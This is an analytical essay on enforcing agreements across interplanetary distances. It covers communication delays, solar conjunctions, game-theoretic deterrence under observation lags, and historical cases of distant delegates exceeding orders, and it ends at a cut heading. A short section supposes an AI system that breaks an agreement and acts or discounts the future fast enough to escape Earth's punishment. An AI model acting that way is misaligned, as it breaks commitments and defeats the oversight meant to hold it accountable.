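# Enforcing agreements across interplanetary distances with automated local enforcement

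## Distance, delay and the steps of enforcement

Interplanetary enforcement means holding people or machines on another world to an agreement when the authority behind it is on Earth. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars and hours to reach Neptune, and a spacecraft takes months or years. An authority on Earth may therefore hear of a breach too late to stop it. One remedy could be a local enforcer, a person or system at the outpost with authority to act against a breach without waiting for Earth. A local enforcer that is a machine, whether a fixed program or an AI system, is called an automated enforcer.

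Few people have written about this exact problem. Space lawyers discuss who may govern off Earth, engineers build spacecraft that run themselves, and historians study governors who were months of travel from their capitals. Most claims about enforcement between planets have to be analogies from such work. The distances and travel times are more certain, because space agencies have measured them and use them to plan missions.

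The problem is also still in the future, because nobody lives on the Moon or Mars. NASA's Artemis II crew flew around the Moon and returned safely in 2026, but Artemis III, due in 2027, will take its four astronauts only to low Earth orbit, to test systems for later landings (NASA, 2026). *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) explains that the first Artemis landing has moved to Artemis IV in 2028. That date is uncertain too. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* reports that NASA's inspector general found the lunar spacesuits may not be ready until 2031, though their maker disagrees. SpaceX's Starship, the rocket meant to carry settlers to Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, and SpaceX cut that flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). NASA's planners put crewed Mars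 missions in the 2030s at the earliest.

### How long a message takes

The one-way delay between two places is the distance between them divided by the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. Cosmos Observatory gives the Moon's distance as about 384,400 km, which light covers in 1.3 seconds. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* puts Mars between 55.7 and 401.3 million km from Earth, and its *Neptune Fact Sheet* puts Neptune between 4,305.9 and 4,687.3 million km. Jupiter orbits at roughly 5.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun, so it is between about 4.2 and 6.2 of those distances away from Earth. Light crosses one of them in 8.3 minutes. (Jupiter's true range is slightly wider, since its orbit is not a perfect circle.)

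| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Question and answer | Transit time, one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | under a week |
| Mars, nearest | 55.7 million km | 3.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes | usually 6 to 12 months |
| Mars, farthest | 401.3 million km | 22.3 minutes | 44.6 minutes | usually 6 to 12 months |
| Jupiter | about 630 to 930 million km | 35 to 52 minutes | 70 to 103 minutes | about 5 years (the Juno orbiter) |
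| Neptune | 4,306 to 4,687 million km | 4.0 to 4.3 hours | 8.0 to 8.7 hours | 12 years (the Voyager 2 flyby) |

Mars rarely comes as close to Earth as it can. The two planets pass each other about every two years, and Universe Today lists passes as near as 57.6 million km in 2018 and as far as 100.7 million km in 2012. The shortest delay in a cycle can therefore range from a little over three minutes to more than five and a half.

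Visiting crews would spend most of their time near the long end of the range. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd traced four possible NASA missions leaving Earth in 2039. While at Mars, crews on long stays would have one-way delays of 15 to 21 minutes, and crews on short stays 17 to 20. A permanent outpost would experience the full range repeatedly.

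### How long a ship takes

Transit time is the time people or equipment spend travelling, excluding any wait for a good time to depart. That wait hardly matters for trips to the Moon. NASA planned about ten days for Artemis II to go around the Moon and back.

Inspectors sent from Earth to Mars may wait longer for a launch window than they spend travelling. A window, when the two planets line up so that a ship can cross on relatively little fuel, comes once every 26 months, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*. McBrayer and colleagues report that the crossing then takes 180 to 360 days, with an occasional opportunity as short as 120. If an authority on Earth decides to investigate a breach the day after a window closes, its inspectors wait up to 26 months and travel for 6 to 12, so they land roughly 32 to 38 months after the decision. They could land in about six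 months if the authority decided just before a window.

On the lowest-energy routes, a crew has to stay at Mars for 300 to 600 days until the planets line up for the return trip. McBrayer and colleagues also describe missions that use much more energy and stay only 30 to 50 days, but the crossing still takes 6 to 12 months each way. Inspectors who had to bring a sample or a witness back to Earth would be away for more than a year, even on the shorter missions.

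### When the Sun is in the way

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction. The Sun's disc blocks radio signals for a short time, and the hot gas around the Sun distorts them for longer. An outage is a period when no signal passes between Earth and the outpost.

How long a solar conjunction disrupts communication with Mars depends on the radio's frequency band. Links become unreliable when the angle between the Sun and Mars, as seen from Earth, falls below about 4° for S-band, 2.3° for X-band and 1° for Ka-band, which has the highest frequency of the three. McBrayer and colleagues found that, across eight conjunctions between 2034 and 2049, Mars will be within 1° of the Sun for an average of 2.9 days per conjunction, within 2° for 11.8 days and within 3° for 19.6 days. At three of the eight, it will never come within 1°.

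NASA stops sending commands before the link fails completely. In November 2023 it sent none to its Mars fleet for two weeks, because gas from the Sun might corrupt an instruction and make a spacecraft do something unexpected. Engineers still expected health reports from the fleet on all but two of those days, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023). Enforcers on Earth could therefore receive evidence of a breach for most of a conjunction but have no safe way to send an order in response.

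The most recent conjunction was worse because NASA had already lost touch with one of its Mars missions. MAVEN, an orbiter that studied the Martian atmosphere, went silent on 6 December 2025. NASA sent recovery commands, went through fragments of tracking data, and twice used a camera on the Curiosity rover to look for MAVEN along its expected orbit, without finding it. The conjunction then interrupted the search, as NASA had planned for no contact with any Mars mission from 29 December to 16 January 2026. NASA has since formally ended the MAVEN mission, Scientific American reports. The case is only an analogy, since MAVEN broke no agreement, but an authority on Earth would have much the same trouble telling a fault from sabotage if its monitor at Mars fell silent.

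A relay satellite could bridge the outage from one of two points on Earth's orbit, L4 and L5, which stay a sixth of a circle ahead of Earth and a sixth behind it. *Lagrange Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth Mars Communications Outages*, a NASA study, explains that whenever the Sun hides one planet from another, the hidden planet's L4 or L5 point is still in view. By McBrayer and colleagues' estimate, the detour would add about five minutes to the one-way delay, for a total of roughly 27 minutes at worst. Congress has also funded a Mars Telecommunications Orbiter, which could launch as early as 2028, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*. The orbiter would not prevent the outage on its own, because a satellite orbiting Mars goes behind the Sun with the planet.

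Shorter gaps occur at Mars itself. In one orbit that NASA has studied for a crewed ship, a sample landing site would be in view for 7 hours 50 minutes at a time and then out of view for nearly 17 hours, on average. A single monitor in that orbit could not observe the site about two thirds of the time.

### Two outposts on Mars

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, each run an outpost on Mars, close enough for their vehicles to reach each other's ground. They have agreed not to mine inside each other's safety zones, the areas around each outpost that the other side keeps out of. They have also agreed not to launch any vehicle above a set size until the other side has inspected it, because a rocket big enough to lift heavy cargo could also drop something on a neighbour.

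The rules cover activities that happen at different speeds. Mining goes on for weeks and leaves a hole, while a launch is over in minutes and nobody can call the rocket back.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already provides some of the legal basis by letting states visit one another's installations on other worlds after reasonable advance notice. But Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, points out that no such case has yet arisen, so nobody knows how the right would work.

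### The enforcement loop

Enforcing either rule takes five steps, which together make up the enforcement loop. Suppose the two states have set up a joint commission on Earth to judge breaches and order the response, an arrangement called central enforcement. Then suppose A's drill crosses into B's safety zone.

1. Detect the breach. A ground sensor near B's outpost picks up the drilling. The sensor is on Mars, so it works as fast as it would anywhere, but its report needs one one-way delay to reach the commission.
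2. Judge it. The commission decides whether the drill really is over the line and whether A has an excuse. Distance does not slow the thinking. It slows the questions, because each request for another camera angle or for A's side of the story costs a full round trip.
3. Order a response. The order, say to cut the drill's power, needs another one-way delay to reach Mars.
4. Act. If a switch on Mars obeys the commission, this takes seconds. If the response needs a person or a machine that is still on Earth, it takes a transit time plus the wait for a launch window.
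5. Review the action afterwards. The record of what happened travels to Earth, and any correction travels back. A mistake therefore stands for at least one round trip, and for far longer if putting it right takes spare parts.

The cost of distance in the first three steps is easy to write down. Let *d* be the one-way delay and *q* the number of questions that the commission sends, one after another, before it can decide. The report takes *d*, each question with its answer takes 2*d*, and the order takes *d*. Compared with a commission sitting next door to the drill, distance adds

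2*d*(1 + *q*).

With three questions (*q* = 3), the exchange takes 2 × 22.3 × 4 minutes, or about three hours, when Mars is at its farthest. It takes 25 minutes when Mars is at its nearest, and between 32 and 35 hours at Neptune. The outpost can keep *q* low by sending everything its sensors record without waiting for a request. It cannot always bring *q* to zero, because the commission may want a measurement that nobody thought to take.

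If a local enforcer judges and gives orders on Mars, the term 2*d*(1 + *q*) drops out of the response time. The review can stay on Earth, where it will take as long as before.

### Slow messages and slow travel

Slow messages and slow travel are separate obstacles, and they defeat an authority on Earth in different ways.

When messages are slow, the order arrives but the situation has moved on. The commission tells the switch to cut the drill's power. In the meantime A's crew may have stopped drilling and taken shelter from a dust storm in a cabin that runs off the same supply. An order that was right when the commission sent it is now dangerous. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* builds a general claim on this kind of case, that jurisdiction decays with distance once replies are slow enough for the facts to change first. The essay offers history and argument in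 support, and no test. (Its upper figure for the delay to Mars, 24 minutes, is also a little high.)

Engineers have already faced a mild form of this problem on Mars. Wang (2025) describes in *Space AI* how NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers check for hazards and steer around them on their own, because a driver on Earth would see each rock too late. The rovers are direct evidence that driving decisions can be made on site, but weaker evidence that enforcement decisions can be, because a wrong enforcement decision harms someone who will want to contest it.

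An order can arrive on time and still have no effect because the switch has failed, A's crew has bypassed it, or the rule requires an inspector and there is none on Mars. Sending the order again does not help, so the commission has to send a ship. Even if the ship leaves at once and crosses in 180 days, the trip takes more than ten thousand times as long as the slowest message.

Slow messages and slow travel are separate obstacles. A commission on Earth could run an enforcer on the Moon more or less by remote control, with a lag of under three seconds, but if the equipment broke, the commission would still have to launch a replacement. On Mars, both messages and travel are slow. Giving an automated enforcer the authority to judge and act deals with slow messages from the first day, but it does little about slow travel, because the enforcer is itself equipment on Mars. If it breaks down, or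 if one of the two states takes control of it, the people who could repair or replace it may be three years away.

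## How much delay enforcement from Earth can bear

An authority on Earth can try to stop a breach in progress, or it can punish the breach later and hope the prospect of punishment deters people. The Space Review lists both adjudication and emergency response among the things that must work despite the delay to Mars. Adjudication can tolerate far more delay, since a verdict may still be useful a year late and a rescue may be useless after an hour.

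### Stopping a breach in time

The completion time of a breach is the time from its start until nobody can undo or stop it. Earth can prevent the breach only if the whole response fits inside that time:

completion time > detection + *d* + decision + *d* + local action,

where *d* is again the one-way delay. The decision includes the round trips for any questions the commission asks. If the response needs people or equipment from Earth, the wait for a launch window and the transit time also go on the right-hand side.

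Nuclear inspectors already use a simpler rule of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates a "conversion time" for each material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency aims to detect a diversion in roughly that time. Conversion time excludes moving the material to the plant and assembling the weapon, so those steps provide the only extra time to choose a response and carry it out. That may be enough on Earth, but planners for Mars would also have to allow time for orders and ships to arrive.

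The example of the two rival outposts on Mars, A and B, shows how much the completion time matters. The delays in this table are real, but the other durations are invented.

| Breach by A | Completion time | Earth's response, Mars nearest | Earth's response, Mars farthest | Can Earth stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining in B's safety zone | 90 days | 15 days | 15 days | Yes, if a switch on Mars obeys |
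| Launch without inspection | 6 hours | 2 hours | 4.6 hours | Yes, but with little to spare |
| Venting B's air supply | 10 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 48.6 minutes | No |

In the mining case, B's sensors detect the drill within a day, and the commission spends two weeks hearing both sides and asks three questions. Signal travel accounts for at most about 1% of the response time. If a solar conjunction blocked commands for another two weeks, the total would still be only 29 days. A would keep whatever it had dug up by then, but the commission could save the rest of the deposit. If A has bypassed the switch, the commission has to send a ship, which arrives 6 to 38 months later, long after the deposit is gone.

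The margin is narrower for the launch. The breach begins when A starts fuelling an uninspected rocket, which leaves six hours later. Detection takes half an hour, deliberation an hour, and closing a fuel valve five minutes. When Mars is at its farthest, the commission still finishes in time with three questions, but with six it needs 6.8 hours and misses the launch. At Neptune, the report and the order alone take at least eight hours to travel.

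The commission can avoid this race by reversing the rule. If A's fuel pumps run only after the commission sends a code, a late message delays an honest launch but doesn't let a dishonest one through. This requires a lock on Mars that A cannot break.

For the air supply, the table allows one minute to detect the leak, two to decide and one to act, with no questions. Even if these steps took no time, Earth could stop the sabotage only when Mars is within about 90 million km, because beyond that the report and the order together take more than ten minutes to travel. In some cycles, such as the one in 2012, Mars never comes that close. Earth could stop the same ten-minute sabotage on the Moon with time to spare.

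### Punishing it later

The threat of punishment can deter A even if the punishment would come after the breach is complete, because deterrence depends on what A expects to happen. If A is a state with money and property on Earth, the commission can punish it by seizing some of them, without sending anything into space. Sending a ship matters more if the outpost breaks away from its home state or no longer needs supplies.

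To see how much delay deterrence can bear, suppose that A and B face the same choice once per period, which economists call a repeated game. A gets *c* in each period while both sides keep the agreement. If A breaks it, A gets a larger payoff, *b*, in each period until the punishment starts, *L* periods after the first breach, and a smaller one, *p*, in each period from then on. A values a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

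Keeping the agreement forever is worth

*c* / (1 − δ),

and breaking it is worth

[*b*(1 − δ^L) + *p*δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Keeping it is at least as good when *c* ≥ *b* − δ^L(*b* − *p*), or

δ^L ≥ (*b* − *c*) / (*b* − *p*).

The left side is the weight A gives today to a payoff that arrives when the punishment starts. The right side compares A's gain from cheating with A's loss when the punishment replaces the proceeds of cheating.

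With *c* = 3, *b* = 5 and *p* = 1, the right side is one half. If A discounts the future continuously at a rate *r* per year, the longest delay that still deters A is (ln 2)/*r*. That is about 14 years at a discount rate of 5% and about 8 months at 100%.

With these numbers, signal delay hardly matters. A 45-minute exchange with Mars would spoil deterrence only if A cared half as much about something 45 minutes from now as about the same thing now. Slow ships matter more, but a punishment that takes 38 months to arrive still deters A if A's discount rate is below about 22% a year.

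The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the gain from cheating. If that gain is 20 instead of 5, the limit falls to about 2.2 years at a 5% discount rate and six weeks at 100%. In the worst case, a ship to Mars would then arrive too late to deter cheating at either rate.

### What game theorists have proved about late news

The standard results on repeated games, called folk theorems, show roughly that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation because nobody gains by being the one to cheat. Most of the early proofs assume that everyone sees everyone else's moves immediately. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, dropped that assumption and found that players can still sustain cooperation, provided that all news arrives within a known number of periods, *K*.

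They divide the periods among *K* + 1 separate games, as a person might play several games of postal chess and move in a different one each day. By the time a game's turn comes round again, news of its last move has arrived. The players have to be more patient, because the moves in each game are *K* + 1 periods apart. In one of their examples, two distant friends exchange gifts by post, and the postmark shows which period a gift belongs to. Reports from sensors on Mars would need reliable timestamps for the same reason.

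Fudenberg and colleagues also allow for news that never arrives, but only under stricter conditions. One version covers two players whose news is almost perfectly accurate when it arrives. Another allows less accurate news, but the players must be able to send each other messages instantly, or at least much faster than they observe each other's actions. This second version fits Mars poorly, because diplomatic messages travel no faster than sensor data.

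*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) shows exactly how much extra patience a delay requires in a simple case. A "grim trigger" player cooperates until someone cheats and then punishes forever. This sustains cooperation if δ exceeds (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *p*), which is the condition above with *L* = 1. Ueda's "delayed grim" player reacts only to the round before last, so δ must exceed the square root of that fraction, which is the condition with *L* = 2. With *c* = 3, *b* = 5 and *p* = 1, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

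Cooperation can survive long delays if at least one other player sees each move immediately. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) studies groups in which some players see each other's moves later than others do. In a three-player example, each player gets 3 when all cooperate. A player who cheats alone gets 4, which falls to 2 once one other player stops cooperating and to 1 once both others do. If everyone sees every move immediately, cooperation requires a δ of at least one third. If two of the players see each other's moves one period late, it requires at least 0.414. However long that delay becomes, the threshold never rises above one half, as long as somebody sees each player's moves immediately.

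The neighbour's reaction alone makes cheating worse than cooperating, with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The distant players' reactions only add to the loss. On Mars, B could therefore deter A even if Earth responded very late, so long as B could immediately take away A's profit. Relying on B would also mean trusting it to judge its own rival.

Delay can help when the evidence is unreliable. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that with imperfect monitoring and a small interest rate, reporting information sooner always reduces the possibilities for cooperation. One explanation is that players can distinguish cheating from bad luck better with a batch of evidence than with a single report, so they punish each other by mistake less often. This benefit depends on saving up reports and delivering them together. Since the delay to Mars only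 makes each report late, it doesn't help in this way unless the commission also chooses to wait for more evidence.

Nearly all of these results are about players who face the same game in every round. A breach on Mars could change the game, for instance by leaving A in control of the only ice nearby. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) extends the method of delayed responses to games whose state may have changed before the news arrives. But it covers only players whose payoffs do not depend on any opening stretch of play, so waiting does not lower their payoffs and the result gives no limit in years on the delay.

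### When later punishment fails

An outpost that grows quickly may be hard to deter. If A can reinvest what it steals and double it every year, a gain now is worth twice as much as the same gain a year from now, and A will discount the future accordingly. With payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, the longest delay that still deters A is equal to the doubling time. If A had factories that could double their own number every month, a punishment that took two months would be too late. (Growth that raised all three payoffs together would have the opposite effect, because A would have more to lose later.)

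Deterrence can also fail if A keeps what it took. Punishment can deter A only if it lowers A's payoff to *p*, below the *c* that A received under the agreement. Suppose A seizes an ice deposit and nobody can take it back. If A still gets 3 per period after every sanction, *p* equals *c*, the fraction rises to 1, and A gains by cheating however short the delay is.

A may also use the breach to destroy the power to punish. If there is a probability *x* that the punishment never comes, the condition becomes

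(1 − *x*)δ^L ≥ (*b* − *c*) / (*b* − *p*).

With the same payoffs, deterrence fails if *x* is above one half, even with no delay. *x* is also higher if a cheat can hide the breach or if the authority might decide a ship is too expensive. A long delay makes all this worse because A can use the time to prepare.

### Violators that work faster than people

An AI system that broke an agreement might work much faster than a human crew. If it worked a thousand times as fast as a person, it could do about a month of human work in the time a message takes to reach Mars and return when the planets are farthest apart. A breach in software might be over in less than a second, too soon for Earth to stop it even on the Moon.

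Speed by itself doesn't make such a system harder to deter. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that lags lasting several periods are especially likely when the periods are very short. But if the system acts a thousand times as often and cares just as much about next year, *L* becomes a thousand times larger and δ moves close enough to 1 that δ^L stays the same.

The limit on delay changes if the system discounts the future by its own working time. At 5% per year of that time, the limit for a system running a thousand times as fast as a person would be about five days instead of 14 years. A message from Earth could still reach Mars within that limit, but a ship could not.

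The designers of an automated system may be able to choose how patient it is. The players in Ueda's proof are reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and reward, and the discount factor, a number in the program, sets how patient they are. The proof is only weak evidence about a real enforcement problem, though, because its players learn by playing the whole repeated game against each other many times, and two outposts on Mars could not break and remake their treaty thousands of times for practice.

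It is also unclear what a punishment would take away from an AI system. A fine deters the system's owner, if the owner still controls the system. It would deter the system itself only if losing the money made the system's goal harder to reach.

### Torres's argument, and how far it holds

Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, makes a broader claim about distance in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Torres argues that settlers on different worlds will become different species with different cultures and will find it hard to trust one another. Each will arm itself for safety, and its neighbours will see this as a threat and arm too. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape such a trap by submitting to a government strong enough to keep the peace, which he called Leviathan. Torres thinks space is too big for such a government,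 and compares the situation to a society where the police arrive three weeks after a robbery.

The figures in the article are for planets around other stars. A signal sent in 2018 to Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light-years away, would arrive in 2038. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would get there around 2098, and Earth would learn of its arrival around 2118.

Torres expects deterrence to fail as well, mostly for reasons other than delay. With so many civilisations, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and a powerful enough weapon might leave nobody able to strike back. Both raise *x*, the chance that the punishment never comes. A frightened civilisation might then attack first.

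The legal scholar John Danaher sets this out as a formal argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018): peace in space needs an interstellar Leviathan, nobody can build one, so settlers cannot rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher replies that this shows only that such a war is possible, which is too weak a reason to stay at home because far-fetched disasters are possible whatever people do. He also expects isolation to make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over. That is plausible for colonies around distant stars, but it does not apply to A and B, who can drive onto each other's ground.

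Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. He calls delays of minutes or hours within the solar system "rather trivial", and compares the delays of years or decades between nearby stars with those of ancient empires. He thinks only delays of thousands of years or more have even some of the consequences Torres describes. He adds that interstellar war would strongly favour the defender, who has better information and shorter supply lines. This makes conquest less likely, but it would also protect a colony that broke an agreement from any force sent to punish it.

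Ćirković is right about deterrence within the solar system, but a delay of minutes matters to someone whose air supply is leaking. His comparison for nearby stars seems too generous. This table shows the highest annual discount rate at which delayed punishment still deters, using the same payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 and, for the stars, Torres's quarter-light-speed ship.

| Destination | Message to Earth and back | Highest rate if the means to punish are already there | Message to Earth, then a ship | Highest rate if a ship must come |
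|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, at worst | 44.6 minutes | over 800,000% | 38 months | 22% |
| Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 8.3% | 21 years | 3.3% |
| Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light-years | 40.8 years | 1.7% | 102 years | 0.7% |

At a discount rate of 5%, a ship sent from Earth could not deter a colony at even the nearest star, though an enforcer already there and awaiting orders could. At 20 light-years, neither could deter the colonists unless they were extremely patient. Torres's conclusion about central enforcement therefore holds for most stars, and even more strongly between galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example in which the victim learns of the cheating two million years after it happens.

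A rough estimate from history also suggests that Earth could not enforce agreements in other star systems. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) reports Kevin Kohler's estimate that a government can cope with taking about three months to send a message one way and six months to move an army. Kohler based this on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Gottlieb infers that Earth could govern out to about six light-months, although a three-month limit on messages would seem to give three. Proxima Centauri is far beyond both distances.

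Gottlieb places Mars well inside Kohler's limit, with a caveat about launch windows. That caveat is a large one because, although messages reach Mars thousands of times faster than the limit requires, an army that had just missed a window would take far longer to arrive than the limit allows.

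## What human delegates have done far from their superiors

A local enforcer can be a person instead of a machine. The joint commission on Earth could post someone it trusts on Mars, who could shut off A's drill without waiting for an order. Before the telegraph, governments relied on governors, generals and ships' captains who had to guess what their superiors would want. How those delegates behaved is only an analogy for this case, because most of them were extending an empire and few were holding two equal rivals to a treaty.

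### Why delegates disobey

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal authorizes an agent to act on the principal's behalf, and the agent uses that authority in ways the principal would not have chosen. *Inadvertent Expansion* (Anderson 2024), a study of conquests that nobody in the capital ordered, explains that the problem arises only when the agent both knows things the principal does not and wants something different.

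Distance made it harder for governments to know what their frontier officers were doing and widened the differences in their priorities. Officers often wrote the only reports the capital received, so they could exaggerate threats and leave out mistakes. They wanted to act quickly against nearby dangers, while ministers at home had to think about budgets and rival powers. Officers also took bigger risks because they expected their government to rescue them if things went wrong, which economists call moral hazard.

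An agent can also present the principal with a fait accompli by seizing territory without permission. By the time the news arrives, soldiers have died for the territory, the public is celebrating, and giving it back would look weak. Ministers who would have refused permission therefore often keep it. Anderson finds that they are most likely to give it up if keeping it risks war or economic isolation.

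Principals can try to choose obedient agents, punish disobedient ones and watch them all. Empires struggled with all three because they had too many remote posts to be selective, the public often treated disobedient officers as heroes, and nobody could watch a man who was months away. A commission for Mars would find it easier to choose enforcers, since it would need few of them, and to watch them, since cameras could send footage to Earth within the hour. But it would still have to wait for a ship to bring a disobedient enforcer home.

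### How often empires grew without orders

Anderson compiled 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power successfully used coercion to take foreign territory that someone else lived on or claimed, and intended to keep it. Anderson classified an expansion as "intentional" if a head of government or senior minister had approved it in advance, and as "inadvertent" if a primary source or at least two secondary sources indicated that no such leader had. Of the 251 cases that Anderson could classify, 55 (22%) were inadvertent.

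The telegraph made a large difference. Where the territory had a station on the global network, 8% of expansions were inadvertent, compared with 38% where it had none. Some of the gap could be because the telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places first. After Anderson controlled for year, distance from the capital and several features of the expanding state, a gap of 23 percentage points remained.

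Distance in kilometres had no measurable effect of its own in that calculation, which suggests that slow news weakened the capital's control more than distance did. A delegate on Mars, only minutes from Earth by radio, would be more like a governor with a telegraph than one without.

A telegraph did not guarantee that capitals controlled expansion, however, since ten of the 55 inadvertent expansions took place in territories that had one. Thomas Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria, advised officers to burn their instructions so that they would not be tempted to read them. Capitals also directed 75 expansions into territories that had no telegraph station.

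The data don't measure how likely a delegate is to disobey, because the 22% is a share of expansions and nobody counted the officers who obeyed. The data also leave out conquests that failed or that the capital quietly rejected, because these rarely appear in the records. Anderson suspects that the true number of inadvertent expansions is higher, since embarrassed leaders had reasons to hide them.

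### Cherniaev at Chimkent and Tashkent

In 1864, the Russian government ordered an army officer, Mikhail Cherniaev, to take the town of Aulie-Ata so that it could join two lines of forts on the Kazakh steppe. He had taken the town by early June. Within weeks he marched on Chimkent, a city about 160 km further on in the Khanate of Kokand, but found his force too small. In August, he told the general staff that he had decided to conquer the city "on my own responsibility".

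Anderson recounts that St Petersburg had to wait at least two months for a reply to a message sent to the front. After Cherniaev's first attempt to take Chimkent, the war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, complained that "communications are so slow that any instructions arrive too late". Cherniaev set out again on 12 September with 1,700 men, reached Chimkent on the 19th and stormed it after a two-day siege. This took less than two weeks, so the capital could not have intervened, and the czar gave Cherniaev a medal afterwards.

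Cherniaev next attacked Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia, and failed, with 16 men dead and 62 wounded. According to *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'* (Morrison, 2014), three of Cherniaev's reports that October did not mention the assault. His immediate superior learned of it from private letters in early November.

In February 1865, Miliutin ordered Cherniaev to do nothing without specific orders and reinforcements. The foreign minister wrote that Russia had decided not to annex Tashkent. Cherniaev set out in late April anyway, saying that the ruler of neighbouring Bukhara threatened the city, and it surrendered to him on 17 June. The czar called the conquest "glorious", and the foreign minister complained of insubordination but considered it unthinkable to retreat now. Russia formally annexed Tashkent in August 1866. By then the czar had recalled Cherniaev, who had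 kept defying orders and had mismanaged the occupation's money, but getting him home took about five months.

Morrison concludes that Cherniaev's superiors had at least tacitly authorised his assault on Tashkent. Officials had been arguing for the city's capture since the late 1850s, and the governor of Orenburg had ordered Cherniaev to free it from Kokand's influence and make it a vassal of Russia. Cherniaev could hardly have done that without conquering it. Morrison adds that the story of a disobedient general suited statesmen who wanted to avoid blame.

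In a companion article, *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* (2014), Morrison argues that Cherniaev affected the timing of Russia's advance but not its direction. The orders he received for 1864 described one frontier for the time being and another, running through Chimkent, for an unspecified later date. He could interpret them as he liked, knowing that officials in the capital tended to approve of victories afterwards.

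If Morrison is right, at least one of Anderson's 55 cases is doubtful. Others may be too, since a case would satisfy the coding rule even if two histories merely repeated the same self-serving story. Both accounts of Cherniaev should still concern a commission on Earth. Clearer orders might have stopped him if Morrison is right, but in Anderson's account he ignored clear orders.

Choosing a more obedient man did not solve the problem either. Konstantin von Kaufman, the war minister's friend and former aide, assured the czar before leaving to govern the new territory that he did not fear supervision. He conquered Bukhara without permission in 1868, and in 1871 he took the Ili region of China despite a categorical order not to. Russia agreed to return Ili only in 1881, when China was ready to fight for it.

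### Peace treaties that allowed for slow news

In the age of sail, two governments could make peace while their navies, unaware of it, fought on for months. Diplomats dealt with this by setting a separate deadline for each sea by which fighting had to stop. Britain and France signed preliminary peace terms on 20 January 1783, and Britain and the United States agreed the same day to stop fighting on the same schedule. The *Armistice Declaring a cessation of hostilities between the United States and Great-Britain* includes the clause requiring each side to return any ship it captured after the deadline for that part of the sea. The treaty that ended the War of 1812, printed in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, has a more detailed schedule.

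| Deadline, counted from ratification | 1783 armistice | Treaty of Ghent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | The Channel and the North Seas | North American coast from 23° to 50° north, and the nearby Atlantic |
| 30 days or one month | From there to the Canary Islands, including the Mediterranean | Rest of the North Atlantic, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies |
| 40 days | | North Seas, Baltic, Mediterranean |
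| 60 days or two months | From the Canary Islands to the equator | South Atlantic, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope |
| 90 days | | Everywhere else south of the equator |
| 120 days | | Everywhere else |
| Five months | Everywhere else | |

The deadlines were shortest near the place where the two sides exchanged ratifications, which was Europe in 1783 and Washington for the Treaty of Ghent. Because the dates were fixed, courts did not have to work out when each captain had heard the news. A captain who captured a ship after the deadline had to return it, even if he believed the war was still on.

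Some famous battles fought "after the peace" broke neither agreement. Britain and France exchanged ratifications on 3 February 1783, according to George III's *Proclamation of the Cessation of Hostilities*, so the last deadline was 3 July. Their fleets fought off Cuddalore in India on 20 June, and America's Best History puts the casualties at about a thousand. The Battle of New Orleans came two weeks after the signing at Ghent, but that treaty ended hostilities only once both sides had ratified it, which they did the month after the battle. The deadlines settled who owned a captured ship but did not prevent deaths in the meantime.

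The Treaty of Ghent was stricter about land. Apart from some disputed islands, each side had to return all the territory it had taken during the war or took after the signing, with no grace period. A commander therefore had nothing to gain from seizing a fort at the last minute.

Much of this could apply to a ceasefire between A and B on Mars. Suppose their governments ratify it on Earth while the outposts are fighting. The order would take at most 22.3 minutes to reach Mars, so a single deadline 24 hours later would leave time to confirm it and recall most vehicles. This would prolong the fighting by only a day, whereas in 1783 a single deadline late enough for India would have prolonged the war in the Channel by months. If a solar conjunction had stopped commands, the deadline would have to be about two weeks later, unless a relay satellite could carry the order around the Sun.

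A and B would have to return any vehicles they captured after the deadline and, as at Ghent, any ground they had occupied, whether before or after it. The 1783 terms also gave safe passage to ships carrying the news, so A and B might promise not to attack or jam the satellites and antennas that would carry news of their agreement. These terms would not restore an air supply that one side had vented an hour before the deadline.

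### Crews that talk less to Earth

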